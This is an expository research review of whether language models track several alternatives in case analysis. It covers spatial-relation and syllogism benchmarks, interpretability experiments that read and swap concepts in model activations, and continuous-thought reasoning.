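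Most of the one-path problems about regions must have been trivial, meaning that the path had at most one relation other than EQ. In the composition table, combining two relations other than EQ gives a single possible relation only when the result is DC, NTPP or NTPPI. One path can therefore lead to one of the other five relations only if the path is trivial. The test set contains each relation equally often, so about five in eight of the one-path problems could be solved by finding the one relation that isn't EQ, or answering EQ if there is none.

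The other problems can be solved by keeping a single case. Suppose A is TPP of B, and B is TPP of C. Then A is either TPP or NTPP of C. If C is NTPP of D, A is NTPP of D in both cases, so a reasoner who considered only one would still be right. The same holds for every one-path problem with a single answer, because if the final list has only one entry, every case along the way must lead to it. A model that keeps a single case by default could therefore still score 90%.

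Keeping one case no longer works when there are two paths, because a reasoner who picks one of the five possibilities on the first path between the reserve and the flood zone will usually pick the wrong one. But there is also direct evidence that models fail to find the paths. Khalid and colleagues found that the share of possible paths appearing in the two small reasoning models' chains of thought shrank exponentially as the number of paths grew. The smaller model also wrote less when there were more paths, as if it had stopped searching sooner. The chain of thought of o3-mini is hidden, but the summaries they inspected showed similar behaviour.

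Models may search in a way that makes the task much harder than necessary. In one chain of thought printed by Khalid and colleagues, the model lists 31 relations among 21 regions, then starts tracing complete routes from the first region to the last. There are 150 such routes, each with nine steps, but they pass through the same few regions, so the problem can be split into 16 short pieces and solved with 11 intersections. A model that traces the routes one by one will run out of space long before it finishes. The model in this example also confuses the code numbers for EC and PO and fails to find an entry it needs in the composition table.

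The experiment may have made the multi-path problems look harder than they are. Khalid and colleagues limited o3-mini to 15,000 tokens, and on some problems it reached the limit without giving an answer. They found that this happened unusually often when the answer was PO, which two relations can't establish on their own unless one of them is EQ.

The other feature is how the prompt presents the composition table. DC followed by DC allows all eight relations, but the published prompt gives an empty list for this pair, which a model could easily read as "no relation is possible". The entry can't affect one-path problems, because once all eight relations are possible on a path, they remain possible to its end, and the problem would have no single answer. It can come up only in problems with several paths, which is where accuracy falls. How much the entry contributes to that fall is unknown.

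*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that search can fail even when there is only one case. They wrote stories about families, schools and workplaces, together with rules such as "people who go to school together are underage". Some of the facts a solver needs are not on any direct route between the two people in the question. For example, working out that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt may require a fact about Wes, who isn't on a route between them.

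Das and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all the rules and only unambiguous stories. It was nearly perfect when it needed no facts off the direct route, but it got every problem wrong when it needed three such facts and seven steps of reasoning. Forgetting a case can't explain the failure, since these stories never leave two cases open. This doesn't show that search also explains the results of Khalid and colleagues, because everything a solver needs in their problems is on a direct route.

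Four versions of the same two-path problem would show which explanation is right.

| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The original problem | Find the paths, follow the cases along them, intersect the lists |
| Every path written out | Follow the cases, intersect the lists |
| The relations that each path allows | Intersect the lists |
| One path, and a request for every relation it allows | Follow the cases |

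If accuracy recovered when the paths were written out, the model's errors would come from failing to find the paths. If accuracy stayed low even then, and the model also left out relations in the last version, it would be losing cases. No one seems to have rerun the multi-path problems on models from 2026, in these versions or the original.

### Assuming one alternative at a time

The stories that Das and colleagues gave to other systems do contain alternatives and require suppositional reasoning. The reasoner assumes one alternative is true, works out what follows, and discards that alternative if it leads to a contradiction. Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars require the same method.

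In one story, John is Mary's child, Mary and Bob are colleagues, and Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. John lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve, who is the child of either Ann or Paul. These two either-or statements give four combinations. John must be underage because he goes to school with Eve. Under the story's rules, underage children live with their parents and colleagues live in the same place, so Mary lives in Rome, and therefore Bob does too. This eliminates the two combinations in which Bob lives in Paris, since he would have to live in both cities. The remaining two differ only in whether Eve's parent is Ann or Paul. It follows from the story that Mary lives in Rome, because she does in both remaining combinations, but not that Eve is Ann's child, which is true in only one.

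Das and colleagues tested neural networks designed for this kind of problem, which are not language models. The best of them did surprisingly well on stories with more open alternatives than the ones they had trained on, scoring up to 79%. But most of these problems had shortcuts that made it unnecessary to consider the alternatives. A problem can therefore include several possibilities without requiring a solver to use them.

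### Listing what a single step allows

To solve a multi-path problem, a model must at least be able to list every possibility that two relations allow when combined. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested this on 32 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It covered nine systems of relations, including RCC-8 and the time intervals. Unlike Khalid and colleagues, Cohn and Blackwell described each relation in words and didn't supply the composition table. Their 1,602 questions about combining two relations have 7,844 correct possibilities in total, about five per question.

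| Model | Released | Possibilities left out | Impossible relations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 6,111 (78%) | 1,061 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2,217 (28%) | 955 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2,437 (31%) | 2,085 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 588 (7%) | 701 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 331 (4%) | 76 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 185 (2%) | 239 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 5,519 (70%) | 3,246 |
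| GPT-5.2, high effort | December 2025 | 138 (2%) | 245 |

Most models left out more possible relations than they added impossible ones, as we would expect if they considered only a few cases. The imbalance is larger than it looks, because there were about three times as many impossible relations to add as possible ones to leave out. But five of the six best results did not show this bias. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 left out hardly any possible relations, and when they made a mistake, it was somewhat more likely to be adding an impossible one.

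The exception among the newer OpenAI models is GPT-5.1, which adjusts how much it reasons before answering. It used an average of only 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2, and it left out 70% of the possibilities. So a model that can list every case when it writes at length may still miss most of them when it answers quickly.

The prompt also made omissions less likely. When a question had several correct answers, Cohn and Blackwell told the model that there might be more than one and asked for all of them. They left this instruction out when there was only one answer, so its presence revealed that the question had several. People rarely include such a hint in ordinary questions.

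To test whether models had simply memorized the published composition tables, Cohn and Blackwell gave o1 questions in which the names of the RCC-8 relations were swapped, so that EQ, for example, meant EC. o1 still answered 80% of the RCC-8 questions correctly, so it wasn't just looking up remembered names. Its accuracy fell to 53% when they replaced the names with made-up words and the descriptions with small text diagrams, though the diagrams may have been hard to read.

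By late 2025, the best models could do a single step of case analysis almost perfectly in the better-known systems. GPT-5 made one mistake in 192 compositions across three runs of the RCC-8 questions. It did worse with RCC-22, a less familiar system for regions with hollows. These results don't show that the models can solve the multi-path problems, since o3-mini failed even when it was given the composition table.

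### Syllogisms and the search for counterexamples

Syllogisms are a useful comparison because they require checking several cases but hardly any searching for facts. A syllogism has only two premises, such as "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". It follows that some chemists are not artists, namely the bakers (assuming there are any), but people give this answer only 3% of the time. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, overlooking that an artist could be a chemist without being a baker.

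Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, gave all 64 types of syllogism to four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and compared the answers with those of 139 people. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best version of PaLM 2 about 75% of the time. The largest version did slightly worse than the second largest. The types that were hard for PaLM 2 are also hard for people. On the example about artists and chemists, larger versions did no better than small ones.

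For the other 37 types, the correct answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give this answer, but PaLM 2 almost never gave it at all, so its accuracy on these types was close to zero. Eisape and colleagues found that asking differently could elicit the answer, and that the problem was especially severe with their step-by-step prompt. They also cut off each response after 75 tokens, which left little room to look for a counterexample.

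They then compared PaLM 2 with mReasoner, a computer simulation of the theory of mental models. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", mReasoner might represent three people: an artist who is also a baker and a chemist, an artist who is also a baker, and someone who is only an artist. From this group it infers that some artists are chemists. With a certain probability, it then searches for a counterexample by changing the group. Here it can replace the first person with two people, an artist who is also a baker and a baker who is also a chemist. The premises are still true, but the conclusion is now false, so mReasoner outputs that nothing follows.

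Four settings control the simulation:

- how many individuals it imagines
- how wide a range of individuals it draws them from
- how often it looks for a counterexample
- whether it weakens a refuted conclusion, for example from "all" to "some", or gives up and answers "nothing follows"

Eisape and colleagues ran mReasoner with 1,296 combinations of settings, and 923 of these runs finished. They represented each run as 216 numbers, which recorded how often it gave each of eight conclusions to each of the 27 syllogisms. One dimension accounted for 77% of the variation among the runs, and it mainly reflected how often mReasoner looked for counterexamples. When Eisape and colleagues placed the four versions of PaLM 2 on this dimension, the larger versions scored higher. This held even after they removed all the correct answers, so greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

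They interpret this as a sign that larger models reason more deliberatively. But they built the dimension from mReasoner's runs and then calculated where PaLM 2 would fall on it, rather than fitting the simulation to PaLM 2 directly. This method gives a position to any set of answers, even one that mReasoner could never produce. The analysis also leaves out the 37 syllogisms on which looking for counterexamples matters most. In these syllogisms, every conclusion about the two end terms has a counterexample, so a reasoner who searched thoroughly would reject them all, but PaLM 2 nearly always accepted one. Its larger versions may make errors like those of a more careful reasoner without looking for counterexamples at all.

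### What helps

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to list the alternatives. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues studied 192,000 written solutions from 18 models and found that the models most often started building a solution before setting out the problem. They then turned the structure of successful solutions into instructions. For dilemmas, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, generate several ways to resolve the conflict, and trace the consequences of each. This raised the strongest models' accuracy on dilemmas by 18.8 percentage points, and similar guidance raised it by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general.

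Weaker models became less accurate with the same guidance. They may be unable to carry out the steps, in which case the instructions only create more chances to make mistakes. The gain on dilemmas also doesn't measure case analysis in the strict sense, because logic can't verify an answer to a dilemma, and weighing several options against each other is different from finding what they all have in common. Results on problems with "or" were mixed, since telling GPT-4 to keep track of the alternatives removed no more fallacies than telling it to reason step by step.

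Letting a model reason more also helps, but it costs more. In Cohn and Blackwell's test, GPT-5.2 answered 89% of all 1,806 questions correctly at its default setting, for about $50, and 92% with high reasoning effort, for about $77. The older o1 cost $560 per run and did worse than GPT-5.2 at either setting.

Another approach is to run the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works only if the mistakes vary from run to run. On the RCC-22 questions, GPT-5.2 was right about 78% of the time in each of three runs, but it was right in all three on only 67% of the questions. It was wrong in all three on at least 40 of the 528 questions, and a majority vote could not have corrected those. Given these figures, a majority vote would have scored between about 73%, which is worse than a single run, and about 83%, depending on how many questions GPT-5.2 got right in exactly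 two runs.

Tree search, in which a program has the model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones, seems well suited to case analysis because each branch could be a case. But a search for a puzzle's solution can stop at the first branch that works, whereas in case analysis one consistent branch shows only that something is possible. The program has to follow every branch to a contradiction or a result, then compare the remaining results. If it prunes a branch because it looks unpromising, it ignores a possible case, which is the mistake the search was supposed to prevent.

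The most reliable remedy is to have the model translate the problem into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a logic program. Two such programs, GQR and SparQ, would answer all of Cohn and Blackwell's questions correctly if the translation were perfect, but translation is the weak point. Cohn and Blackwell cite work on puzzles about directions in which this method raised accuracy markedly, and later work in which accuracy fell as the number of statements grew. If a model translates each statement correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will translate a problem with 31 statements perfectly only 73% of the time. Specialized neural networks also get nearly perfect results on the multi-path problems, even when they have to learn the composition table from examples.

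A logic program also can't restore a case that the model drops when translating the problem. If the model translates "the door is not both locked and alarmed" as "the door is neither locked nor alarmed", the program will draw valid conclusions, but from one case instead of three.

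## Does a model hold several candidates internally before it writes?

A model that writes about one case out of three may still have represented the other two in its activations. But finding several concepts active at once isn't enough to show that the model represents them as alternatives. Suppose the concepts of both animals become active when a model reads "The box holds a spider or an ant". That would be equally consistent with the model representing "a spider and an ant", or it might mean only that the sentence mentioned both words. An even split between "spider" and "ant" in the model's next-word probabilities wouldn't distinguish these explanations either.

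Whether two concepts are alternatives depends on how the model uses them. If a box contains only a spider or an ant, everything in it must have at least six legs, because a spider has eight and an ant has six. Suppose researchers could replace one of these animals inside the network with a bird, which has two legs, without changing the text. If the model was keeping both alternatives open, the conclusion should fail whichever animal they replaced. If it had settled on the spider, replacing the ant should make no difference. Asking whether something in the box must have eight legs would distinguish "or" from "and", because the answer is yes only if the box contains both animals.

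| How the model uses the two animals | At least six legs, with the ant replaced? | At least six legs, with the spider replaced? | Must something have eight legs (nothing replaced)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As alternatives | no | no | no |
| As both present | no | no | yes |
| Settles on the spider | yes | no | yes |
| Settles on the ant | no | yes | no |
| Doesn't use them | yes | yes | unpredictable |

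No published study seems to have run this test, but the tools for it exist. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes how to read unwritten concepts from a model's activations and replace one with another. The group worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025.

### Turning an activation into a list of words

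Their tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer's activation, both at the same position and at every later position *t′*. The result is a grid of numbers, known as a Jacobian matrix.
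2. Average these matrices over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. This gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply the activation of interest by *J*, which estimates what that activation typically contributes to the final layer.
4. Apply the calculation that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word or piece of a word.

In symbols, the first two steps are

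*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over passages and over positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

and the other two are

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W* is the model's own table for converting activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves the activation's general tendency to bring up a word. The word may not appear immediately. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the question. The model wrote "lightning" only when it came to name the thought.

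Two older tools show why this matters for finding alternatives. The logit lens skips the first three steps and applies the model's final calculation directly to an intermediate layer, which works well only when that layer is near the end. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the eventual answer at every layer. The Jacobian lens is the best of the three at finding concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer, although it is the least accurate at predicting the next word. A tool that mostly predicted the next word would only reproduce the spread of probabilities over possible next words.

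Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the network's depth. The lens gives mostly unreadable results before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 it mainly shows the next word. The layers in between contain concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### How many concepts are active at once?

The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. The vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so adding up enough of these directions may produce any activation, usually in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore set a limit, *k*, and define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of at most *k* word directions. They describe the choice of *k* as somewhat arbitrary and use 10, 16 and 25 in different experiments. The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment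 of the network whose contents can be counted exactly.

To estimate how many directions are active, researchers rebuilt activations from more and more word directions until adding another improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took about 25 directions. Those directions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

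The J-space probably holds fewer separate concepts than the few dozen described in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that several of the 25 words may describe aspects of a single object or scene. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study. According to that theory, the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They compare the 25 words with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, and suggest that the J-space may be better understood as holding one "state of mind" than dozens of separate contents.

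A further experiment supports their objection. The model read lists of 80 comma-separated words, and at each comma Gurnee and colleagues checked which list words were among the lens's top 25.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Word directions active at one layer | about 25 |
| Unrelated list words present in at least one layer from 38 to 92 | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at layer 79 alone | 1 or 2 |
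| Related list words, such as animals, present in at least one layer | nearly all 80 |

When the model read a list of unrelated words, only the most recent few were among its active concepts, and that number stayed the same as the list grew longer. When the words were related, nearly the whole category became active within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. For example, after reading only "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "submarine" among its active concepts.

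This makes alternatives hard to recognize. The possibilities in a typical "or" sentence are related, like a kitchen and a car as places to leave keys, so both might be active only because the model is representing a category. "Whale" was also active for a shark, even though nothing about a shark suggests that it might be a whale. If two possibilities had nothing in common, though, a given layer might have room for only one or two such unrelated concepts.

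When the model read the names of eight animals and then a colour, most of the animals disappeared from the lens's list after that one word. The change of topic removed them rather than the passage of time, since words within a category stayed active long after the model had read them.

### Exchanging one concept for another

A concept may be active without affecting the answer. To find out whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another and see what the model writes. If *V* contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", they first calculate *c*, the amount of each in the activation *h*. They then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

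*h*(new) = *h* + *V* · (swapped *c* − *c*).

For example, if the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the procedure subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant".

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it there with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that required one unwritten intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

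The direction for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly without changing the reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

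They also tested whether the J-space affects the answer more than the rest of the activation does. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations from several prompts that implied it, then split the average into a J-space part and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variation, changed 28%, but only 6% when they prevented it from altering the J-space in later layers. For questions of this kind, a small, readable part of the activation therefore has most of the influence on the answer.

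Swaps often fail on other material, though. Swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, across topics such as capitals and languages, but swapping small numbers failed in all 48 trials. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly active. An unchanged answer in the spider and ant test could therefore mean either that the model ignores the animal or that the swap failed. Running the same swap on a sentence that mentions only one animal would help distinguish these explanations.

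Swapping one internally active word for another also shows that a model can choose a word well before writing it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. The example involves only one planned word, so it doesn't show that the model considers two rhymes and then picks one.

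Another experiment did present the model with two options. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. It then asked the model to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Though the prompt named both strategies, only the one that fitted the outcome was strongly active by the end of it. Swapping the words for one strategy with those for the other reversed the choice in both directions.

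The model seems to have dropped one option, which was reasonable because the outcome had already determined which one to take. None of the main experiments tests whether a model keeps two options open when nothing has yet determined the choice.

### When several active concepts are not alternatives

The closest example of rival answers comes from a task in which the model counted the characters in each line of a passage without writing the count down. After a line of 40 characters, "forty" was active, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These numbers may have been candidates, active together because the count was uncertain. On Opus 4.5, the top number matched the true count only 14% to 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

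However, the model may represent similar numbers with similar directions. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they found 26 and 29 active alongside the intermediate result 21. Nothing in that calculation makes 26 a serious candidate, and they attribute such nearby numbers to the way their method breaks down an activation while a concept is still forming. The numbers around forty could have the same cause.

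A variant of the counting task comes closer to case analysis. The model had to give the first letter of the count, and for a line of 46 characters it correctly answered "F". Every number in the forties begins with F, so a model that was unsure between 45, 46 and 47 could still answer confidently by using only what the candidates share. The researchers then replaced all the numbers from 40 to 49 with their counterparts from 60 to 69, and the answer became "S". Because they changed all the candidates together, the result can't show whether the model was using one count or several. Replacing only 46 would be more informative.

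Concepts can also be active together because they are successive steps. In the sum above, the model has to compute 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers became more active together in the early part of the middle layers, before each reached the top of the list in turn. Swaps show that the numbers have different roles. Replacing 21 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made 133 the most likely answer (63 × 2 + 7), while replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely (63 + 7). A list of the words active in those early layers would not show these roles, so the three numbers could easily be mistaken for rival answers.

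In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying an unrelated sentence. Words for both were active even at a single position, the "ook" of "crookedly". When one kind was active, the other was too 46% of the time. Pairing fruits and animals across different prompts gave a comparison figure of 53%, so the two concepts did not noticeably suppress each other. The model was clearly asked to think about both concepts, not to choose between them, but nothing in the lens's output would distinguish the two cases.

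By contrast, when the model had to think about citrus fruits and also work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer were active at the same position only 9% of the time, compared with 29% for the shuffled pairs. They tended to appear at different positions in the copied sentence. The answer, 7, was active somewhere in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task. Working out the consequences of two possibilities is more like doing two calculations than thinking about two kinds of object. A model might therefore be able to keep two possibilities active but struggle to draw conclusions from both at the same position. It could still work on them at different positions, so anyone who inspected only one position might miss one of the possibilities.

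Sometimes a concept is active because the model has to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name a country the sentence was *not* about. Removing "France" from layers 38 to 54 made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. The same removal barely affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence was about. The model evidently used the concept to exclude France as an answer. If "France" and "Italy" were both active here, only "Italy" would be a candidate, because the model has already ruled out "France".

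A word may also be active only because it occurs in the prompt. When the researchers named a concept without telling the model to do anything with it, the concept reached the top of the lens's list in most trials, almost as often as when they told the model to focus on it. The phrase "a spider or an ant" is likely to activate both animal names even in a model that doesn't use the "or".

### Imagining something without believing it

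To represent a possibility, a model also needs some way to mark it as merely possible. According to Leahy and Carey, young children lack this marking when they imagine one outcome and treat it as a fact. One experiment suggests that language models can keep what they imagine separate from what they have read.

Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "Python" became much more active in the J-space. They also removed the J-space part of the activation and measured how strongly the rest represented the code as Python. This measure hardly changed when the model only imagined Python, but rose sharply when it read real Python code. They found the same difference when they asked the model to imagine that a sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a word was in capitals, with 24 examples of each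 kind of change.

So the model represented the imagined language without re-encoding the code as if it were in that language. This is better than what Leahy and Carey describe in young children. But the prompt contained the real code and an instruction to imagine something false. When the context doesn't settle whether the keys are in the kitchen or the car, the model has no such evidence to separate its guess from the facts. The experiment also doesn't show that later reasoning would use the difference between the imagined language and the real one.

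A model can hold incompatible information in different parts of the same activation. When researchers replaced a model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a question about a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" representation had been active in both tasks before the swap, but only the questions about the language depended on it. After the swap, the model held two answers about which language the passage was in and used different ones for different tasks, but nothing suggests that it compared them as rival possibilities.

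### What the lens can't find

The lens lists only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. For example, "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, but it needs a list of words in advance and sometimes shows the final answer too early.

A more serious problem for finding possibilities is that the lens gives words without the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects the three. The sentence "It is not true that the door is locked and the alarm is on" leaves three cases open, and describing them takes the words "locked", "unlocked", "on" and "off". But a model that represented only two of those cases, "locked and off" and "unlocked and on", would need the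 same four words, and so would a model that represented all four combinations, including the one the sentence rules out. Even a perfect list of active words therefore wouldn't show which cases the model had represented.

In another extension, which partly addresses this problem, they trained a model to describe an activation in short phrases and rewarded it when the activation could be rebuilt from those phrases. For faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which links an action to its object and timing. Such phrases could in principle include "or", "either" or "might". However, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, after an adjustment for how the numbers in an activation vary together. The paper's examples also don't test whether the method can find alternatives.

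Alternatives might also lie outside the J-space, so finding no second candidate with the lens doesn't show that the network has none. When a model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines in about the right places, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and changing numbers in the J-space didn't move the line breaks. The count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

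Dehaene and Naccache are not convinced that concepts compete for entry to the J-space in the all-or-nothing way that their theory of the brain predicts. They suggested testing whether two concepts interfere with each other. The J-space researchers added such tests and then wrote that the J-space seems to have a limited capacity, but that it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. The number of possibilities a person can keep in mind may therefore be a poor guide to the number a language model can.

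The researchers also work for the company that makes the models they studied. Outside researchers can't examine Claude's internals, but the team has released its code for use on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

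### Is the limit in what a model computes or in what it keeps?

A model that misses a possibility may never have computed it, or may have computed it but failed to keep it available for later steps. The evidence on the J-space favours the second explanation, but only indirectly, because it concerns concepts in general rather than possibilities specifically.

The network computes far more than the J-space contains. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write, it could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with one unwritten intermediate step fell to almost nothing when they did this across the widest range of layers. The small set of concepts in the J-space therefore seems to matter most when the model has to use the result of one unwritten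 step in the next. The researchers also gave a model a blend of two country names as a single input. The early layers reflected the mixture, but the middle layers usually represented only one country.

A concept that leaves the J-space is not necessarily lost. Attention lets a model look back at the activations at every earlier position, so the animals that disappeared from the lens's list after the first colour were still available earlier in the text. In human working memory, by contrast, an item that drops out may be gone for good. But the model may not use everything it can look back at. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store facts about a person in one format while discussing that person and in another afterwards. The models could use only the first format to answer explicit questions about those facts.

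A layer can use information from an earlier position only if a lower layer had already computed it there. If a model works out a new case at layer 80, layer 50 at the next position can't use it. The model has to write the case down to make it available to all layers, because written words enter the network at the first layer. This fits another result of the removal experiment, in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. It would also help explain why GPT-5.1, which wrote very little in Cohn and Blackwell's test, left out so many possible relations.

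If this account is right, "or" should be easier than "if" or "not both" for a model answering without written steps. With "or", the prompt names each alternative, so the model can attend to those words from its lowest layers. With "if" or "not both", the model must first work out the unnamed cases, which leaves fewer layers for using them. Writing all the cases into the prompt should remove most of this difference. If a model still failed to use some of them, the problem would lie in how it uses possibilities rather than in computing them or keeping them available.

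## Do alternatives survive when a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

A written chain of thought requires choosing one word at each step. After "The keys are in the", a model might give "kitchen" a probability of 60% and "car" 40%. The program running the model then picks one, say "kitchen", and feeds in its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. That embedding would be the same if "car" had been impossible, though later steps can still use attention to access the earlier activations that made both words likely.

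Some researchers feed a vector, called a continuous thought, back into the model instead of a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a continuous thought isn't limited to a single word, so it could in principle represent several next steps at once, but it leaves no text for a person to read.

### Two kinds of continuous thought

The simpler kind is a soft token, which blends the embeddings of all the candidate words in proportion to their probabilities:

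soft input = Σ *p*(*k*) · *e*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability the model gives to word *k*, *e*(*k*) is that word's embedding, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the keys, the soft input is 0.6 times the vector for "kitchen" plus 0.4 times the vector for "car". In practice, researchers drop the least likely words and rescale the rest. The method needs no extra training because the result lies between embeddings the model was trained on.

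The other kind of vector is the final layer's activation, which the model takes back as input without first turning it into word probabilities. This vector doesn't have to be a blend of words, so a model needs training to use it. The best-known training method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts from written solutions and replaces more of the written steps with these vectors at each stage of training.

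### Following every route at once

The case for parallel alternatives rests on a proof about finding routes. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) considered prompts that list one-way connections between points, then name a starting point and two destinations, only one of which can be reached. They proved that a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can solve every such problem up to a fixed size. It needs roughly as many continuous thoughts as there are steps between the two points that are furthest apart.

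When a network with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing, the best known upper bound on the steps it needs grows with the square of the number of points. But nobody has proved that fewer steps wouldn't be enough, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

For example, suppose there are five points with the connections A→B, A→C, C→D and E→D, and the question is whether D or E can be reached from A. Each point has its own dimension, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on.

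| Continuous thought | Points reached | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| First | A, B, C | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0) |
| Second | A, B, C, D | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The first layer collects the two ends of each connection in one place. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the starting point of every connection. At first the thought contains only A, so A→B and A→C match, and the network adds B and C. At the next step C→D also matches, which adds D. E→D never matches because no connection leads to E. After each step, a filter removes faint traces of other points and makes the remaining weights equal, and the network rescales the vector to length 1. In general,

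thought *c* = (1/√*N*) · (sum of the embeddings of the *N* points within *c* steps of the start).

To answer, the network compares the last thought with the two destinations. D scores 0.5 and E scores 0, so the answer is D. A model reasoning in words would have to write B or C first, and if it wrote B, it would reach a dead end and have to go back.

Finding a route is easier than case analysis because D counts as reachable if *any* route leads there, so the network can add the routes together without comparing them. Like a list of active words, a sum of word vectors doesn't record which facts belong to the same case. A network could avoid this by using a separate direction for each whole case, but the proof doesn't show that a trained model would do so.

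### Why training might preserve the other routes

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch, using a version of Coconut. The problems came from ProsQA, a set of puzzles that give rules about made-up categories, such as "every wug is a blicket", and ask which of two categories something belongs to, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With continuous thoughts, the model was nearly always right. Models of the same size that wrote out their reasoning, or didn't reason at all, solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%.

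The trained model searched much as the proof describes, but it gave some points more weight than others. When it produced its first continuous thought, connections from points it had already reached received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other connections. By the fourth thought, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but connections on the correct route still received 2.23. So the model had begun to favour one route well before it answered. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) followed a similar model for six steps and found that strong new candidates appeared less often in the later ones.

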